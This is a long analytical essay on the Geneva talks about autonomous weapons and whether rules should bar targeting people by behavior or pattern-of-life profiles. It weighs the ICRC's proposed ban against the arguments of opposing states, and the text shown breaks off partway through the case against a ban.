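# Should autonomous weapons be barred from targeting people by behavioral or pattern-of-life profiles?

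## Target profiles and the state of the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes whatever matches its target profile, a set of sensor readings or characteristics that people fix in advance. A profile can describe objects such as tanks, but the dispute here is about profiles that describe people, especially those based on behavior, such as where people walk, whom they meet and what they carry.

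Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto in practice. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done most of the work, and its documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Most proposed bans would cover every autonomous weapon that targets people, whatever kind of profile it uses, so a ban on behavior profiles alone would be much narrower.

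### From activation to strike

Suppose an officer expects an armored column on a stretch of road and sends up a drone that can circle there for an hour. Before launch, engineers and the officer's staff have defined the target profile as an object of a certain length, with a turret and a hot engine at the rear. Once the officer activates the drone, nobody intervenes. Its camera and heat sensor take readings of whatever passes below, and software scores how well each reading fits the profile. When an object's score passes a threshold, the drone dives. The humans decided in advance that anything looking like this, on this road, within this hour, was a target, but nobody looked at that particular tank and decided to destroy it.

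Target profiles work well for tanks because few things resemble them and civilians do not drive them. Once the software has recognized a tank, there is little doubt about what it is. Profiles based on a person's visible status work the same way but are less reliable. A camera may be able to pick out a soldier's uniform, but army medics also wear uniforms, and a soldier who has just surrendered is still wearing his.

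With a behavior profile, someone has to infer from the sensor reading what the person is. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, or a herder in a district where most households own a gun. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Someone who visits a watched house three times a week may be an armed group's courier or the household's cook. Longer surveillance gives analysts more evidence, and they call the resulting record of a person's or group's routine movements and contacts a pattern of life. The United States has used such patterns in "signature strikes", in which human operators attacked people whose names they did not know.

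The inference can fail even when the software works well. Suppose one in every thousand people who use a road is there to plant a bomb, and a profile catches 90 percent of the bombers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Among a thousand people, it will probably flag the bomber and about ten others. Roughly one match in twelve is correct. A tank profile with the same error rates would be right far more often on a road where most of the traffic is enemy tanks.

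### Lawful targets under the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, starts from the duty of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and direct attacks only at fighters. A person can become a lawful target through status or conduct. Soldiers in a state's armed forces, except medics and chaplains, are targets by status because they belong to that organization, so they may be attacked at any time, even while asleep. Civilians become targets by conduct when they take a direct part in hostilities, such as by shooting at troops or laying a mine in their path, and they lose their protection only while they are participating.

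Members of armed groups who wear no uniform are hard to classify under this scheme. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL, holds that a person whose lasting role in such a group is to fight remains a lawful target between battles. Governments disagree about how much wider this category of lawful targets should be.

Behavior can therefore matter in law either as conduct that removes a civilian's protection, such as laying a mine, or as a clue that someone belongs to an armed group. Visiting a house is at most such a clue. A farmer with no tie to any armed group who buried a bomb on Tuesday and is hoeing his field on Thursday is a protected civilian again, though the police may arrest him. A pattern of life compiled over weeks describes past behavior, but the legality of attacking a civilian like this farmer depends on what he is doing now.

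Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Not every state has joined the treaty, and Türkiye reminded the GGE in September 2026 that it has not, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. In an autonomous weapon, the matching threshold partly implements the rule on doubt. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt should prevent an attack, perhaps months before the weapon is used. Attackers must also spare anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness.

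Much of the targeting software that has drawn public attention is decision support, meaning that it proposes or ranks targets and a human decides whether to attack. Lavender, the Israeli program that rated people in Gaza as suspected militants, is of this type. Such a system may rely on a behavior profile as heavily as any weapon could, but a rule on autonomous weapons would not formally cover it. This is true even if the human approves each name in a few seconds, because on paper that person still makes the decision.

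### Three possible rules

The broadest proposed rule would forbid all anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC wants this because it doubts that armed forces could use such weapons without a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The clause in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) extends to any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons", so it covers profiles based on uniforms as well as those based on behavior.

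A narrower rule would allow uniforms as triggers and forbid only profiles that infer from conduct, movement or contacts that a person is a lawful target. This would address the weakest inference, but it would be hard to draft. A weapon that returns fire at whoever is shooting also responds to behavior, though of the least ambiguous kind, and the drafters would have to decide whether to forbid it too. In a war against fighters without uniforms, the narrow ban would come close to the broad one, because a sensor that can't recognize a named individual must rely mostly on conduct. Neither the GGE's draft of December 2025 nor the ICRC's list of amendments contains such a clause.

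States could also add no ban and rely on existing IHL and human control over the weapon. This is Russia's position. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate sees no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. On this view, whether a behavior profile is lawful depends on the circumstances of its use, as with most other means of finding a target.

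Many delegations favor a two-tier approach, which means banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A state can support this approach and still oppose the ICRC's ban, because the banned tier could instead contain only a clause repeating that weapons incapable of complying with IHL are unlawful.

### The drafts from 2022 to 2026

Limits on targets entered the GGE's reports with little notice. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the talks, mentions no such limits under 2022, when the group adopted a brief report about states' responsibility and their duty to comply with IHL. Its 2023 entry includes a call for states to limit the "types of targets" a system can engage, as well as the duration and scope of its operations. The phrase neither includes nor excludes people, so a commander could meet this limit on targets by confining a weapon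 to armed men near a certain bridge.

The CCW's parties then gave the group the new task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so that nobody had to concede in advance that the result would be a treaty. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked through successive drafts that delegates called the rolling text. The July 2024 version, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), defines LAWS as weapon systems that, "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further human involvement. The Chair issued two more versions that November. According to Digital Watch's summary, the 8 November version would prohibit the use of LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Another version followed on 12 May 2025.

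The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, replaces that prohibition with a softer statement that context-appropriate judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law. It prohibits outright weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians, but it does not prohibit targeting people as such. The prohibitions it does contain would bind a state using autonomous weapons even without this text.

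Two provisions further down, in a list of measures that states "should" take, are more relevant. One repeats the 2023 limit on types of targets. The other would have states keep each weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects" to reduce harm to civilians.

There is some confusion over the phrase "military objects". The ICRC maintains that earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", and cites this paragraph of the draft along with one in the May 2025 text, but the words "by nature" do not appear in the December text. A military objective by nature is military by its own character, such as a tank, missile, radar or warship. Other things become military objectives through their use, location or intended purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers,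 so a weapon sent against it may arrive after it has returned to civilian use. Limiting targets to military objectives "by nature" would exclude the bus. Whether "military objects" would also exclude it depends on how one reads the phrase, which is not the usual legal term.

For people, the two wordings may have had much the same effect. Taken literally, a restriction to objects excludes all human targets, in uniform or not. But it would have excluded them only indirectly, through a recommendation about where and how to use the weapons, and military lawyers often count enemy soldiers among "military objectives". The ICRC evidently did not want to depend on that reading. In its paper, it asks for the restriction to military objectives by nature and, separately, for an express ban on targeting people.

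The draft report that the Chair circulated on 7 July 2026 contained neither the ban nor the restriction on targets. The restriction was removed sometime between December and July, a period in which one other rolling text came out, on 5 June. In August the ICRC wrote that the lack of a ban and the removal of the restriction "significantly undermine" the draft, but in the same paper it urged states to adopt the draft and start negotiating from it.

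The last week of talks did not bring the text closer to the ICRC's position. The United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records in den Bosch presenting a revised version on 3 September and explaining the main changes. He had cut a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while others would have seen "should" as weakening their existing duties. The additions did not include a ban on targeting people. Switzerland called the result "a possible landing zone" and warned against further deletions.

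The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day; UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch presented the report to the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later and said it covered a definition, the application of IHL with "related prohibitions", human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. At the same meeting, Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes. Russia had been able to join the consensus even though it still saw no need for any new prohibition. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report falls short of the progress states had made, but that they could begin negotiations from it.

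### Paragraph 25 and the behavior profile

The definition, in paragraph 25 of the report, caused trouble until the end. Shortly before adoption, Robert in den Bosch read out the understandings behind it, according to the United Nations transcript. He explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function.

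He then distinguished between two terms in paragraph 25, a set of potential targets (or their characteristics) and a "specific group of targets". The specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, and his example was "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If those people supply only a category or class, and the system determines which members of it to identify, select and engage, the system still falls within the definition. The December draft had similarly said that a weapon does not escape the definition just because an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

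A behavior profile is normally a class in this sense. If a staff loads the description "anyone digging within five meters of this road after dark" and lets the weapon search, the system finds the people who fit, so the weapon is a LAWS however carefully the staff wrote the description. If the staff instead watches four men bury a bomb and sends the weapon after those four, the attackers have determined the group. By implication, a weapon that can do only this falls outside the definition. A weapon that could also work from the general description would presumably still fall within it, because the definition emphasizes capability.

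"Everyone who enters this house tonight" is less clear, but it looks more like a class than a formation somebody has identified. The attackers do not know who will come, so the system would have to establish that person by person. The attackers might still argue that they determined the group by choosing the house.

This means that the agreed elements apply to the weapon, not that a behavior profile is unlawful. Those elements are not yet rules of any treaty. Türkiye stated for the record before adoption that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later revision.

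### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but their proposal failed. According to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

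*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night of the talks. Løvold, who blames both countries, works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

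The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, still described the coming work in two-tier terms. He told Agence France-Presse that the next two years should establish which weapons IHL allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). So a delegation can still propose a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, or a narrower one on behavior profiles, but any one of the 128 parties can keep either out of the result.

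## The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC has made the fullest case for the ban. From 2015 it asked governments to agree on limits to autonomous weapons, without saying whether those limits should be law or only policy. On 12 May 2021 it called for a treaty. In its position paper of that day, the ICRC (2021) asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that apply force against people. It also asked for limits on the rest, such as confining them to targets that are military objectives by nature and to places without civilians.

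The 2021 paper put ethics first among its reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) argues for the same ban almost entirely on legal grounds.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty language for the ban as paragraph 35 bis of the GGE's report. It would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The clause covers weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army could not buy an anti-tank drone and load it with the profile of a soldier. It would not cover a drone that targets tanks, even though the drone kills the crew, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

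### Judging every strike in advance

The legal argument starts from the fact that nobody can judge the person being targeted just before an autonomous weapon fires, as a soldier with a rifle can. The ICRC therefore reasons that all the legal judgment has to happen before activation. At that point the officer must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, no matter who triggers it, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. She must also allow for any change she could reasonably foresee.

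This depends on treating the attack as starting at activation, and the ICRC concedes that states disagree about when an attack starts. The ICRC places the start at activation because only humans can make the assessments the law requires, and no human is involved after that. It also points out that several of the CCW's rules on mines apply from when soldiers lay the mine.

An officer launching an autonomous weapon can predict that a military radar will still be a lawful target in an hour, but a person's legal status can change within seconds. If a rifleman is knocked unconscious, nobody may attack him. A civilian who loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities can regain it just as suddenly by stopping. The officer therefore can't know at launch which people will still be lawful targets forty minutes later.

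The ICRC doubts that a weapon could detect a change in a person's legal status by itself, because engineers have to write a profile in terms of things that sensors measure, such as shape, heat and movement, while legal status often depends on intent and circumstances. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Although his actions would look the same on camera whatever his motive, he keeps his protection from attack if he wants the weapons for personal gain and loses it if he is taking them to the enemy, because he is then participating directly in hostilities.

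A human sentry might not know the thief's purpose either. But he could shout at the man, follow him or call for someone to stop him at the road, and the rule on doubt requires him to hold his fire in the meantime. Engineers could follow that rule too by leaving theft out of the profile. So the example is a strong reason not to use as triggers theft and, by extension, most of the conduct that a behavior profile would rely on. It is a weaker reason against a profile of someone firing a mortar, whose purpose is fairly plain, and no reason against a profile based on uniforms.

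For soldiers in uniform, the ICRC relies on the protection of people who are hors de combat. On an uninhabited island held by an enemy garrison, an autonomous weapon would be very unlikely to hit a civilian, and every healthy soldier except medics and chaplains would be a lawful target. The legal objection would mainly concern soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the ICRC thinks no profile can cover all the ways people can be wounded or try to surrender. It adds that sending swarms of such weapons could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. If software could reliably recognize wounded and surrendering soldiers, most of the legal case for banning the weapons on that island would be gone.

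The ICRC finds the use of autonomous weapons against humans "difficult if not impossible to reconcile" with the need for targets whose legal status will stay the same until the strike. It does not say that every such use is already illegal, which is partly why it wants a new rule. It notes that disarmament treaties have also covered some weapons that could be used lawfully. Opponents of the ban argue that because some uses may be lawful, each should be judged separately under existing law.

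In 2021 the ICRC objected to a common argument for autonomous weapons, that machines may follow the law better than tired and frightened soldiers. It said that humans use autonomous weapons too, so the comparison should be between people striking targets they have chosen and people releasing a weapon against targets they have not specifically chosen. The correction is fair, but it doesn't settle which practice kills fewer civilians. The ICRC asserts that autonomy makes things worse.

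In a campaign paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust promises of clean high-tech war, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, since people apparently still chose most of the human targets in those wars.

### The mine ban as a precedent

An anti-personnel mine goes off when somebody steps on it, and the soldier who laid it does not know who that will be. The ICRC therefore calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons and takes the history of their regulation as a model.

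States first tried to limit the harm from mines by requiring precautions. A 1980 CCW protocol restricted their use, and a stricter 1996 version required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. A large majority of states then decided that this was not enough, and in 1997 they banned mines that a person sets off. Paragraph 35 bis borrows the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from the 1997 treaty.

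The analogy works well on two points. In both cases the victim triggers the weapon, at a time and place the user has not chosen. The 1997 treaty shows that governments can protect people without banning a whole technology, since it left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC finds the same distinction in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention exempts certain munitions only if, among other conditions, each bomblet can detect and engage "a single target object", which legal commentators take to mean vehicles and equipment.

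In other ways an autonomous drone is unlike a mine. An ordinary pressure mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child, while a weapon with a camera might. Mines also stay in the ground for decades after a war, while a drone might circle for only an hour. The 1996 rules tried to address mines' long life with time limits, but states went on to ban anti-personnel mines anyway. They could be confident that the precautions were inadequate because they had years of casualties as evidence. The ICRC itself says that the mine ban rested on experience of indiscriminate effects.

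Newer weapons have no comparable record. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said in August 2026 that there was no confirmed evidence of anyone using fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, though things were moving that way (United Nations, *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service*, 2026). When a journalist asked about three civilians whom an AI-guided weapon had allegedly killed in Ukraine, Gisel could not comment on the case.

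The ICRC argues that the best time to ban a weapon is before armies have it. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, both before the weapons were used on the battlefield, and the ICRC counts these among the most successful disarmament agreements. It contrasts them with the mine ban, which sharply reduced casualties, but some military powers will not join that ban while potential rivals keep their mines.

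These earlier bans support the argument about timing better than they support this ban. Delegates in 1995 knew what a blinding laser would do to an eye, but the effect of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon on civilians would depend on its sensors, its software and where an army uses it.

### Digital dehumanisation and bias

Article 36, a British advocacy group, and Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition it belongs to, add a moral argument. In its comments on the 2024 draft, Article 36 said the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons all arise because the user relies on a general target profile instead of choosing the specific target. When the target is a person, the campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation". Sensors reduce the person to a set of measurements, software compares these with a profile, and the result determines whether the person lives. They think this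 wrongs soldiers as well as civilians.

Concern about digital dehumanisation extends well beyond autonomous weapons. Laura Varella, who works for the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, writes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) of "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation" in Iran and Gaza, and in border control and policing elsewhere. Much of that software advises people who make the final decision, so a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not cover it. Someone who objects to digital dehumanisation therefore has reason to want much more than paragraph 35 bis.

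Bias is the campaigners' other main concern. In comments on the draft text in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, so "racism, sexism, ableism and other societal biases" would kill people. It called this a key reason for the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) also cites algorithmic bias, along with the loss of human dignity.

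Software trained mostly on images of one ethnic group will tend to make more mistakes about others. A profile of adult men may match a tall fourteen-year-old boy. On a thermal camera a crutch can look like a rifle, and a deaf man will not hear a loudspeaker telling him to stop. If analysts assume that fighters are male, civilian men face a greater risk than women doing the same things. Behavior profiles also require someone to decide what normal behavior looks like, perhaps in a society they know only from surveillance footage.

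Soldiers have prejudices too, and there is no combat record for comparing their errors with those of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon. But a prejudiced soldier at a checkpoint endangers the people who pass it, while an army can copy a bad profile into a thousand drones.

### If the weapon made no mistakes

If engineers built a weapon that struck only lawful targets and always spared the wounded and the surrendering, most of the arguments so far would no longer apply. An officer could activate it without fear of an unlawful strike on a protected person, the comparison with mines would no longer hold, and the weapon would not mistake crutches for rifles. The concern about misuse would remain, because a dictator could change the profile and kill dissidents just as accurately.

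The argument from human agency and dignity would also apply however good the targeting algorithm was. The ICRC argued in 2021 that a morally responsible decision to kill requires a human being to deliberate, and that without this nobody has recognized the dignity of the person who dies. It calls killing without such deliberation "death by algorithm". A machine also cannot show restraint, whereas a soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide not to.

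The best reply to the argument from dignity is that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the law does not require him to find out. If his shell does not violate the dignity of the men in the trench, it is hard to see why a drone that recognizes their uniforms would. People also deliberate before the drone attacks, when they write the profile and when they choose to launch. And if the shelling would also kill a family in a nearby farmhouse whom a flawless drone would spare, the family could reasonably object to dying for the sake of the soldiers' dignity.

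Defenders of the ban can answer that the gunner aims at a place where he has reason to think there are enemy soldiers, while the drone searches for people and detecting them triggers its attack. That difference is real, but it's not obvious why it should matter more than the family's lives. The argument about restraint seems stronger to the extent that soldiers do sometimes let an enemy go. But artillery also offers little chance of that, and the ICRC does not want to ban it.

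The tank crew is a problem for the dignity argument too. An autonomous weapon that destroys their tank kills them without anyone having thought about them, and paragraph 35 bis would allow it. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but says they are most acute when the weapon targets people directly. Dignity is therefore a reason for the ban, but it probably wouldn't persuade a government that expected the weapon to save civilians. For weapons that engineers can actually build, the case for a ban has to rest more on the risk of unlawful killing.

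### Human rights and police use

In 2013, before the Geneva talks began, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, Christof Heyns, called on states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on an international framework. He argued that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have power of life and death over people.

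The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, addressed autonomous weapons in its 2018 General Comment 36 on the right to life. It said that states should not develop or operate them unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right and other international law. This condition and the pause Heyns wanted both fall short of the permanent ban the ICRC called for.

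Human rights law matters most outside war. An army may attack enemy soldiers for their status alone, but the police have no equivalent group they may target. The ICRC, citing a briefing on autonomous weapons by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, says that officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It concludes that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably be incompatible with those rules and fears that police and security forces would acquire them anyway. It also warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could obtain them.

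Targeting people by behavior profile would be especially hard to defend in police work. Someone running from a crowd toward a government building may be an attacker, a protester or a clerk who is late for work. Before shooting, an officer has to judge whether this person threatens someone's life now and whether anything short of lethal force would be enough.

Some border guns might need little change to fire on people without human approval. The ICRC reported in 2021 that remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and bases already selected human targets on their own. As far as it knew, a person still had to authorize each use of force, although manufacturers had offered versions that did not require this. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a rule limited to use in war might not apply to border guards in peacetime. This may be one advantage of paragraph 35 bis, which also forbids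 development and applies "in all circumstances".

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has long called autonomous weapons morally repugnant. In a July 2024 report to the General Assembly, he repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law. This prohibition would be narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

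His joint appeal with ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric on 25 August 2026 comes closer. They warn that the world is dangerously close to "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Yet they ask states only for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" and do not say what it should prohibit. At the United Nations briefing that day, Gisel had to explain that the proposed bans covered unpredictable weapons and anti-personnel ones, and that the ICRC did not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

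### Which states want the ban

In 2021, ten delegations jointly called for a new CCW protocol that would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, among others. Human Rights Watch (2021) lists them as seven Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay) along with Palestine, Sierra Leone and the Philippines. Brazil, Chile and Mexico instead proposed banning weapons that make life-and-death decisions or lack human control.

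The State of Palestine later submitted a proposal to the GGE that would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", which is nearly the ICRC's wording. Stop Killer Robots (2024) counted 12 submissions for Guterres's 2024 report that mentioned the need for a ban on targeting people.

Much larger numbers circulate in the debate, but none of them measures how many governments would ban the targeting of people. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm, counts 130 states that have at some time favored a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and 76, including 70 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft elements. At the Review Conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument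 on autonomous weapons*. A month earlier, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee.

In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states that backed negotiations on the Chair's draft. The 44 included eight of the ten delegations from 2021, all except Argentina and the Philippines, although the draft did not contain the ban the ten had asked for. France, Germany and Pakistan also signed the paper.

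The organizations that most want the ban accept that it may have to wait. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes the ban as critical for protecting civilians but unlikely to come soon. At the GGE's last session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to extend the prohibitions to weapons that target people, but said such changes "can wait for negotiations".

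Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also gives priority to starting negotiations and points to a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate from the draft would be enough if they all agreed to call one, but they would still have to be persuaded to add the ban.

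## The case against a separate ban

The governments that resist new law on autonomous weapons have mostly argued against treaties in general and said little about a ban on targeting people, so their best case against that ban draws partly on those broader arguments. It consists of four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. The first is that the law already forbids unlawful attacks with any weapon. The second is that enemy fighters are lawful targets, so a rule that protects them from one weapon needs its own justification. The third is that machines could spare civilians because they have better sensors and no fear. The fourth is that a ban would bind those who obey it while their rivals went ahead with the weapons.

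### Whether existing law is enough

Killing a farmer who is clearing a ditch is illegal whether a sniper or a drone does it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would add nothing to his legal protection. The only strikes it would newly forbid are ones that are now lawful, such as an attack on an enemy platoon in an empty forest, and opponents can fairly ask what anyone gains by forbidding those.

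In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States maintained that IHL already contains the prohibitions that autonomous weapons need. It said the legal duties fall on the people who use a weapon, so the weapon itself does not have to make legal judgments. It added that states had for decades used weapons that select and engage targets "without legal controversy", citing Aegis and Patriot, which shoot down aircraft and missiles. These examples are weak evidence against a separate ban because their target profiles represent objects, which the ICRC's clause would not cover. The sixteen-page submission does not discuss a ban on targeting people.

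American policy treats people differently from objects in one respect. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against missiles and other equipment, but not weapons that target people. It also requires tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and other countries' militaries don't have to follow it.

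Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule may be worth having even if it forbids some harmless acts. Speed limits apply even to people who could safely drive faster, because drivers misjudge and police can measure speed more easily than recklessness. Belgium made a related point at the March 2026 GGE session, saying that commanders need a clear framework because they will have to answer for what these weapons do, according to the United Nations transcript. WILPF reported that the ICRC told the same session that the text should also clarify how existing rules apply and add specific measures. The strength of this reply depends on how many lawful uses the ban would forbid and how often commanders would misjudge without it, and nobody has figures for either.

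### Where the opponents stand

On 31 August 2026, the first day of the GGE's last session, the Holy See and Sri Lanka asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Britain, Türkiye, the United States and Russia spoke later that morning without answering them, according to the United Nations transcript. The Chair had told delegations to keep to the definition, so their silence is weak evidence of their position on a ban.

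That morning, the American delegate proposed adding "with lethal force" to the definition, and the Russian delegate proposed "causing death to a person". Russia argued that the group's mandate covers lethal weapons, so strikes that damage only infrastructure fall outside it. Russia's wording would have centered the definition on people's deaths, though the text had no rule against targeting people.

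Russia and the United States both oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Russia told the GGE that month that ending without recommendations to the Review Conference would "really not be a tragedy". The United States has been more willing to discuss wording, but in 2026 it proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding result.

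On 4 September, hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that the group's work should not serve as a step toward a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. She added that the references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Her position excludes any treaty ban, including one on targeting people, but she did not discuss people as targets.

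There is less on record from Israel and India. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty in November. In December 2023, India voted with Russia, Belarus and Mali against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India has argued that the subject belongs in the CCW, but a government could object to the forum and still favor a ban.

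Britain also stresses existing law, but it does not belong in this group. In August 2026 it backed the draft's phrase "control and human judgment". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that the United States had refused the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In November Britain supported negotiations but left the legal form of the outcome open.

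### The draft articles of 2023

Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States have proposed a rival model of prohibition. Their draft articles, as summarized in the American submission, would forbid designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians or to spread terror among them. They would also forbid designing a weapon whose strikes would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm or would not be the responsibility of commanders and operators.

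A weapon that selects fighters by their behavior would pass all of these tests. Its designers intend it to target fighters, even if it often targets farmers instead. Some of its strikes would harm no civilians, so it would not invariably harm them. The officer who launches it remains responsible.

The draft articles would instead regulate each use. Soldiers who rely on a weapon to select targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well they expect the weapon to perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is. So relying on a behavior profile that would be unlawful on a quiet night could be lawful if a convoy were due within the hour.

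A lawyer applying the ICRC's clause would need to know only what the target profile represents, while one applying the draft articles would also have to establish what the officer knew and what else he could have done. The draft articles are fairer to an officer in an emergency, but they give an engineer no clear reason to leave behavior profiles out of a weapon.

### Fighters as lawful targets

An army may kill an enemy soldier with a shell or a bomb while he is eating breakfast. Supporters of a ban have to explain why the army may not kill him with an autonomous drone, especially since it would probably kill him with a shell instead.

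States have protected soldiers from particular weapons before, but usually because of what the weapon does to the body. Exploding bullets, poison and blinding lasers cause suffering beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of the fight. An autonomous drone with an ordinary warhead wounds people much as a grenade does. States banned anti-personnel mines mainly to protect civilians.

The ban could also lead to soldiers' deaths. Suppose ten soldiers hold a hilltop post and two hundred attack it at night. A gun that fires automatically at anyone crossing the wire might save the ten, but paragraph 35 bis would forbid it no matter how well they had fenced and marked the ground.

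The ICRC answers that a soldier can be wounded or surrender at any moment, so a ban protects people whom the law already protects. This argument is convincing for a drone that searches a forest for an hour. It is less convincing for the gun on the hilltop, where nearly everyone crossing the wire is attacking, although a wounded man crawling back through the wire might also set it off.

### Sensors and fear

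The American submission argues that software can identify targets more accurately by combining data from several sensors, and can make strikes more precise by choosing aim points and angles of attack. It also says these systems can give commanders "tactical patience", meaning time to watch a situation develop before ordering a strike. It warns that bans would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.

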